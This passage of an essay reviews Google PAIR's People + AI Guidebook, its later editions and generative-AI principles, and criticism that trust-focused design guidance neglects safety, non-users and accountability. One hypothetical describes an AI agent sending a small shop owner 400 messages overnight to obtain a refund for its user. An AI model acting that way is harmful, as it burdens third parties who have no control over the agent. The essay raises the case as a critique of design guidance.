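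Twenty-nine people completed the survey. Sixteen were researchers and 12 were data scientists, with some people in both groups, and only three had worked specifically on requirements. Data was their strongest subject, and all 29 said their projects specify data requirements. The most popular single item was identifying data sources, with 21 votes. Yildirim and colleagues found the reverse, probably because the two studies asked people with different jobs.

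Only 12 of the 29 respondents selected the item about whether AI is a feasible solution. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that just 40% of participants consider this before using AI. The survey doesn't quite support that, because it asked people to select items they thought "should be or are" addressed, which mixes opinion with practice. Still, 12 is a low number for a question that both the 2017 article and the Guidebook put near the beginning. The most common difficulty, chosen by 17 respondents, was that it is unclear what AI models can and cannot do. Designers and product managers had told Yildirim and colleagues much the same.

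On trust, 19 people selected explaining how a product uses people's information, and only ten selected explaining the AI's limitations. Calibrated trust depends mainly on explaining those limitations, but with so few respondents, a gap of nine votes is suggestive at best. Ahmad and colleagues have weaker support for their conclusion that teams should address every guideline on their list. They base it on at least one person having selected each guideline, which would be true of almost any list.

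### Later editions and generative AI

PAIR published a second edition of the Guidebook on May 18, 2021. It updated the six chapters and added the workshop, the case studies and a set of design patterns, which are short pieces of advice with examples. Czerna (2026), in *The rulebook for designing AI experiences*, counts 23 patterns, arranged under questions such as how to explain an AI system to users. Yildirim and colleagues describe the second edition. Their paper came out in April 2023, too early to cover most of the generative AI products that followed.

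Those products led many people to the Guidebook. According to Czerna, its traffic rose 560% between February and August 2023. *People-centered AI*, Google's description of a session on generative AI products at its 2024 developer conference, calls the Guidebook "recently updated". The 2021 edition is therefore no longer current, and PAIR now keeps it at a web address marked "v2".

Design Principles FTW's *Principles for AI design by PAIR* (2025), a copy made in August 2025, lists the five principles of the newer version:

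- Design for the appropriate level of user autonomy.
- Align AI with real-world behaviors.
- Treat safety as an evolving endeavor.
- Adapt AI with user feedback.
- Create helpful AI that enhances work and play.

The first principle covers when people are willing to hand a task to an AI, how they can control it, and when to leave the task entirely to people. This develops the older advice about tasks that people want to keep for themselves. The second principle makes a larger change, with PAIR warning that people may use a product for tasks and subjects its makers didn't expect, and may behave quite differently from how people behave in the standard tests and training data. The 2017 article assumed that a team could identify one need and decide what counts as an error. That is much harder with a chatbot that people use for both tax questions and bedtime stories.

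The new principles are also more general than the 2019 exercises. PAIR advises teams to develop safeguards for different levels of risk, but the principle itself doesn't include a way to decide which level a product has reached. The running app exercise, by contrast, included an exact threshold for action.

Some of the older advice doesn't transfer easily to generative AI. According to Czerna, IBM researchers argued in 2024 that Google's and Microsoft's guidelines were meant for AI that classifies, ranks or predicts. A plant app is either right or wrong about poison oak, so "80%" at least has a clear meaning. A generative system asked for a letter of complaint may write a different one each time, and several might be good. IBM's principles therefore include preparing users for varied results, letting them shape the results, and helping them find flaws in text that sounds plausible.

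Recent writing about the Guidebook has been slow to cover the newer version. Zhao and Xu, in their 2025 chapter on design standards, cite Google's guidelines as of 2022. Czerna, writing in April 2026, describes the 2021 patterns and considers the work on generative AI unfinished. Czerna recommends the guidelines as "thinking tools rather than compliance documents" and suggests using PAIR's worksheets to structure a design critique, which is similar to how participants in Yildirim and colleagues' study already used them.

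Czerna also argues that Microsoft, Google and IBM developed their guidelines independently and still reached similar conclusions, which suggests that the shared advice is fairly robust. That independence is doubtful for Microsoft and Google, because Microsoft's researchers had Lovejoy and Holbrook's article among their sources in 2018 and both companies drew on the same academic research. Some of their agreement probably comes from these shared sources.

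## Criticism that trust design leaves out safety and accountability, 2019 to 2026

Critics of design guidance for AI argue that guidelines from several companies, even when they agree, all leave out safety and accountability. The guidance addresses one product and its users, mainly through explanations, controls and the handling of errors. But some harms fall on people who never use the product, some begin in the model, and some go unrepaired because nobody is accountable for them. A team could therefore earn the right level of trust from its users without addressing those harms.

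At a hypothetical bank, loan officers use a program to score applicants. They know the program is wrong about one applicant in ten, and they double-check doubtful cases. Their trust is calibrated, which is the Guidebook's goal. But an applicant the program wrongly rejects has never seen it and may have no way to find out who is responsible.

Some critics also suggest that design guidance replaces other safeguards, so that companies and governments do less than they otherwise would. This claim needs much more evidence than a claim about what the guidance leaves out, which anyone can check by reading it. Critics would need to find cases in which a company or government had the guidance and did less to provide other safeguards because of it.

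The critics mostly object to the general approach, not to Holbrook. Chancellor's *Toward Practices for Human-Centered Machine Learning* (2023) quotes him with approval. Knowles and Richards's *The Sanction of Authority* (2021) mentions neither him nor the Guidebook. Wong, Madaio and Merrill's *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022) examines 27 AI ethics toolkits, including PAIR's What-If Tool and Microsoft's HAX Workbook but not the Guidebook.

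### What the guideline literature concedes

Some of the best support for the critics comes from people who wrote or studied the guidelines. Two of Microsoft's 18 guidelines deal with social effects, one on matching social norms and the other on mitigating social biases. One participant in the Microsoft study praised an autocomplete feature for suggesting both "him" and "her". But Amershi and colleagues accept that a system can follow both guidelines "and yet impact people's lives or livelihoods in a consequential manner". They were discussing ethical concerns, and by "impact" they clearly meant harm. For example, software that writes to rejected job applicants could be polite and free of stereotypes while the decisions behind the letters were unfair.

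The Microsoft researchers added that evaluators can't fully check ethical guidelines by inspecting an interface, and that what evaluators notice may depend on who they are. The researchers' results suggested that a diverse group finds problems that members of a majority might miss. They also thought that semi-autonomous vehicles, robot-assisted surgery and financial systems might need their own guidelines. They never offered their list as a safety check, so it would be unfair to treat it as a failed one, and a manager who took a completed list as ethical clearance would be misusing it.

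Wright and colleagues found that only seven of the roughly 190 guidelines from Google, Microsoft and Apple dealt with fairness. Many of the seven were vague, such as "Commit to fairness", and they attributed this vagueness to a shortage of widely adopted techniques. They also warned that a few very large companies control the guidance and may have reasons to emphasize different things from everyone else.

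They gave no example of such a bias, but the Guidebook contains a possible one. Google PAIR advises teams to avoid explanations that would reveal private data or proprietary techniques. Keeping data private protects users, but keeping techniques secret mainly protects the company. PAIR does tell teams to consider a partial explanation before deciding to give none, and to weigh the effect on user trust. This advice is reasonable for a plant app but works less well for the bank, because the rejected applicant has the most reason to want an explanation and the bank's designers aren't measuring that applicant's trust.

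As a remedy, Wright and colleagues offered an open website where anyone could contribute guidelines. This would broaden authorship but wouldn't oblige any company to follow the guidelines. They called many existing guidelines aspirational and wanted research on how closely companies follow them.

The complaint about harms that begin in the model applies less to Google's guidance than to Microsoft's or Apple's, because Google's includes advice on data and reward functions. But that advice often reached designers who worked with pretrained models and had no say in how those models were trained.

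### People who never use the product

Chancellor, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, studies how machine learning can detect signs of mental illness in social media posts. Chancellor defines human-centered machine learning as a set of practices that give human and social concerns the same weight as technical innovation. One of these practices is to look beyond the user.

Chancellor uses face recognition in an airport as an example. A designer would normally think of the user as the traveler or the customs agent who reads the result. But the camera may recognize someone walking past in the background, and the system may have been trained on photographs of people who never agreed to that use. In a post for GroupLens, a research lab at the University of Minnesota, Chancellor points out that a passenger who opts out may spend longer in security or face closer scrutiny.

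The Guidebook would help the customs agent a good deal, because the agent could see how confident the system was about a match and learn when to check a passport by hand. This would indirectly help a traveler whom the system had confused with someone else. PAIR's advice on weighing errors could also help, because it allows a team to count harm to a passer-by. In Lovejoy and Holbrook's troll example, a false positive harms the person the site insults. But the team decides whose harm to count, and passers-by have no way to make the team include them.

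Chancellor also wants teams to acknowledge that their decisions about machine learning are "political". For instance, laws and police habits affect who has a mugshot, but a system that predicts criminality from mugshots rests on the assumption that the people photographed are the people who commit crimes, and that their faces reveal it. High precision on such data would show only that the model was good at reproducing police habits. Lovejoy and Holbrook's advice to choose labels with experts might not expose the problem, since experienced police officers could share the assumption. Chancellor also admits to having sometimes treated a diagnosis as yes-or-no in mental health research, which leaves out relapse and recovery.

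Chancellor's disagreement with Holbrook is narrow. Chancellor quotes his remark to engineers, "Don't expect Machine learning to figure out what problems to solve", and recommends his approach of studying people's needs first, but objects that studying needs doesn't settle whether to use machine learning at all. Lovejoy and Holbrook also asked this, but they meant whether machine learning would serve users better than the alternatives. Chancellor asks whether anyone should build the system, and would let the communities it affects refuse it.

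The difference matters for one of Chancellor's own projects, which considered using a model to hide graphic posts about mental health from content moderators. Moderators might truthfully say they need to see fewer such posts, and the model might meet that need, but they could still have unsafe working conditions and psychological trauma. Their employer might have to address those problems by changing pay and company structure. Chancellor develops the idea of refusal less, and doesn't explain who would speak for a community whose members disagree or what would make a company listen.

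Herrmann (2024), in *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, makes a related proposal for organizations. He reviewed 18 papers on AI guidelines and used them to update older principles for designing technology and work together. He thinks people indirectly affected by a system should be able to influence or even veto its results, though his review doesn't test how a veto would work in practice. He also thinks colleagues as well as software should explain what the system does. He observes that someone may trust a system because they trust a person who trusts it, which gives calibrated trust some value beyond the user. For example, a patient who relies on a doctor benefits if the doctor knows when to doubt the diagnostic software, but has no protection if the doctor's confidence is misplaced.

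The problem is more serious when software acts for its user instead of advising them. Suppose a customer asks an AI agent to get a refund from a small shop, and it sends the owner 400 messages overnight. The customer may understand the agent perfectly, have a stop button and be delighted with the refund, but the shop owner has no such button. PAIR's newer principle on user autonomy covers the customer, but in this case the shop owner needs protection.

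### Who has to answer for the system

Knowles, of Lancaster University, and Richards, of IBM, make the most thorough case that designing for users can't produce accountability. They write that "The general public are not users of AI; they are subject to AI." They criticize a common model of trust in which a person judges someone's ability, benevolence and integrity, decides whether to accept the risk and then acts. PAIR cites the 1995 paper by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman that introduced those three qualities, and its similar list for products is ability, reliability and benevolence.

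Knowles and Richards argue that members of the public can't follow this process for AI. They often don't know that they are dealing with an AI system, they lack the expertise to judge it or its risks, and they usually can't refuse it. Someone who distrusts a plant app can delete it, which loses its maker a customer, but a loan applicant who distrusts the bank's program has no comparable way to punish its maker. Distrust therefore puts little pressure on the company to improve.

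Knowles and Richards conclude that public trust must rest on institutions, much as patients trust hospitals without examining each doctor's training. Developers would document their systems in a form that outside auditors could use. The auditors would need agreed evidence for qualities such as fairness, a record of past decisions similar to case law, and the authority to act against a harmful system. Knowles and Richards consider internal ethics boards useful but insufficient, because the company is checking itself.

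This is a good account of what accountability requires, and the Guidebook's trust chapter contains little like it. PAIR's advice to launch only if the product can meet the quality bar described to users is sound, but the team both sets that bar and judges whether it has met it. PAIR also suggests using outside sources that people already trust to "jump-start" their trust in a new product. In its example, a running app first shows routes from the local parks department's website and introduces its own recommendations later. The department's name gives users good reason to trust its routes, but not the app's later recommendations, which the department has never checked.

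The chapter does include some redress for users. A flight-booking service might promise to pay customers the difference if the price of their ticket drops. The company bears that cost, but it writes the terms and pays only its customers.

Knowles and Richards are less convincing about explanations. They claim that explaining to the public how a system works could reduce trust by implying that ordinary people are supposed to check it, but their paper is theoretical and does not test this. They also want the public to be able to challenge AI systems in court, but a rejected applicant needs some explanation of the decision to know whether there is anything to challenge. Many people also knowingly choose to use chatbots, so the public are not only subject to AI. The two sides are close on the hardest cases, since PAIR's call for complete disclosure of sentencing software resembles Knowles and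 Richards's demand for documentation that experts can audit, but Knowles and Richards would also give those experts the power to act on what they find.

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020), a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, combines design with outside checks. He recommends technical practices such as keeping audit trails, and managers who invite staff to report problems and who publish failures. He also recommends independent oversight by regulators, certifying bodies and auditors, and by insurers, who can compensate people when things go wrong. He prefers the word "trustworthy" because people trust some systems that don't deserve it. Some of the practitioners Yildirim and colleagues interviewed used "trust" to mean both that people trust a system and that it deserves their trust.

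*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), an overview of the field, describes another version of his scheme with four levels: team, organization, industry and government. The Guidebook belongs mainly to the team level. On this view, a company needs both design guidance and regulation, which serve different purposes.

One of Shneiderman's examples, the Boeing 737 MAX, illustrates the division. He writes that the designers of its automated MCAS system believed it could not fail, so the manual didn't describe it and pilots weren't trained to switch to manual control. MCAS also depended on a single sensor. PAIR's advice to explain limits and plan for errors applies directly to the missing training, and following it might have saved lives. The advice helps much less with the sensor, an engineering fault that passengers had no way to discover. But aviation already had regulators,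 and the crashes still happened. Independent oversight makes accountability possible but doesn't guarantee safety, and Shneiderman himself says that his list of oversight bodies needs much deeper discussion.

### Whether the guidance displaces other safeguards

The claim of displacement rests mainly on Wong, Madaio and Merrill. In 2021 they collected 57 candidate toolkits and chose a varied set of 27, including 16 made at least partly by technology companies. They read all 27 to see what work each called for, who was supposed to do it and what help the toolkit provided.

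Most of the toolkits treated ethics as technical work for individual developers and data scientists, even when they also described fairness as a social problem. Many included advice to consult the people a system might affect, but did not explain how to find or involve them. They also offered little help to employees who met resistance. IDEO, a design firm, wrote in a set of cards that every team member should feel able to raise a "Pause flag" if a feature doesn't seem human-centered. The quoted instruction does not cover what happens if a manager wants to ship the feature anyway. Only one of the 27 toolkits included resources for organizing at work.

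Wong and colleagues suggest that toolkits may discourage investment in other approaches, and that practitioners may not recognize a problem as ethical if no toolkit mentions it. Knowles and Richards similarly worry that companies will use documentation to "whitewash" AI, for example by turning the documentation into another set of terms and conditions. Both concerns are plausible. A manager with little time for ethics may well spend it on a worksheet. But Wong and colleagues read documents and didn't observe teams, and neither paper identifies a company that dropped a safeguard because it had a toolkit.

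Without better evidence, displacement remains a reasonable suspicion. A researcher could compare similar teams before and after they adopted the Guidebook, and count how often they tested for harm to non-users or paid for an outside audit. Internal records might show a company citing its design guidelines as a reason to skip a review, and lobbying documents might show it citing them against a proposed law.

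Yildirim and colleagues found that some practitioners had more power to object because the Guidebook gave them a published document to quote. This is only weak evidence against displacement, since they studied design work rather than outside oversight.

The cruder accusation that trust design is just persuasion also fits the Guidebook poorly. PAIR tells designers to reduce trust when a product has less data than users might assume, which a company that only wanted more trust would have no reason to do. The running app in the Guidebook warns people who go out after 6pm that its routes don't take street lighting into account. PAIR's advice on increasing automation is less careful: "Automate more when trust is high, or risk of error is low." High trust is a bad reason to automate if that trust is misplaced. The sentence would fit the rest of the chapter much better with "and" in place of "or".

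Wong and colleagues recommend that companies keep using toolkits but add methods for identifying the people a system affects, help with explaining technical results to them, and support for employees who want to act together. Their sample includes a toolkit that the ACLU of Washington helped make, which gives community groups questions to put to officials and to companies selling automated systems. The Guidebook could borrow from this without much difficulty by adding a blank to the exercise in which a team sets a threshold for action. The team would fill in who outside the team will see the number and whether that person can stop the launch, although only the company or a regulator could grant that power.
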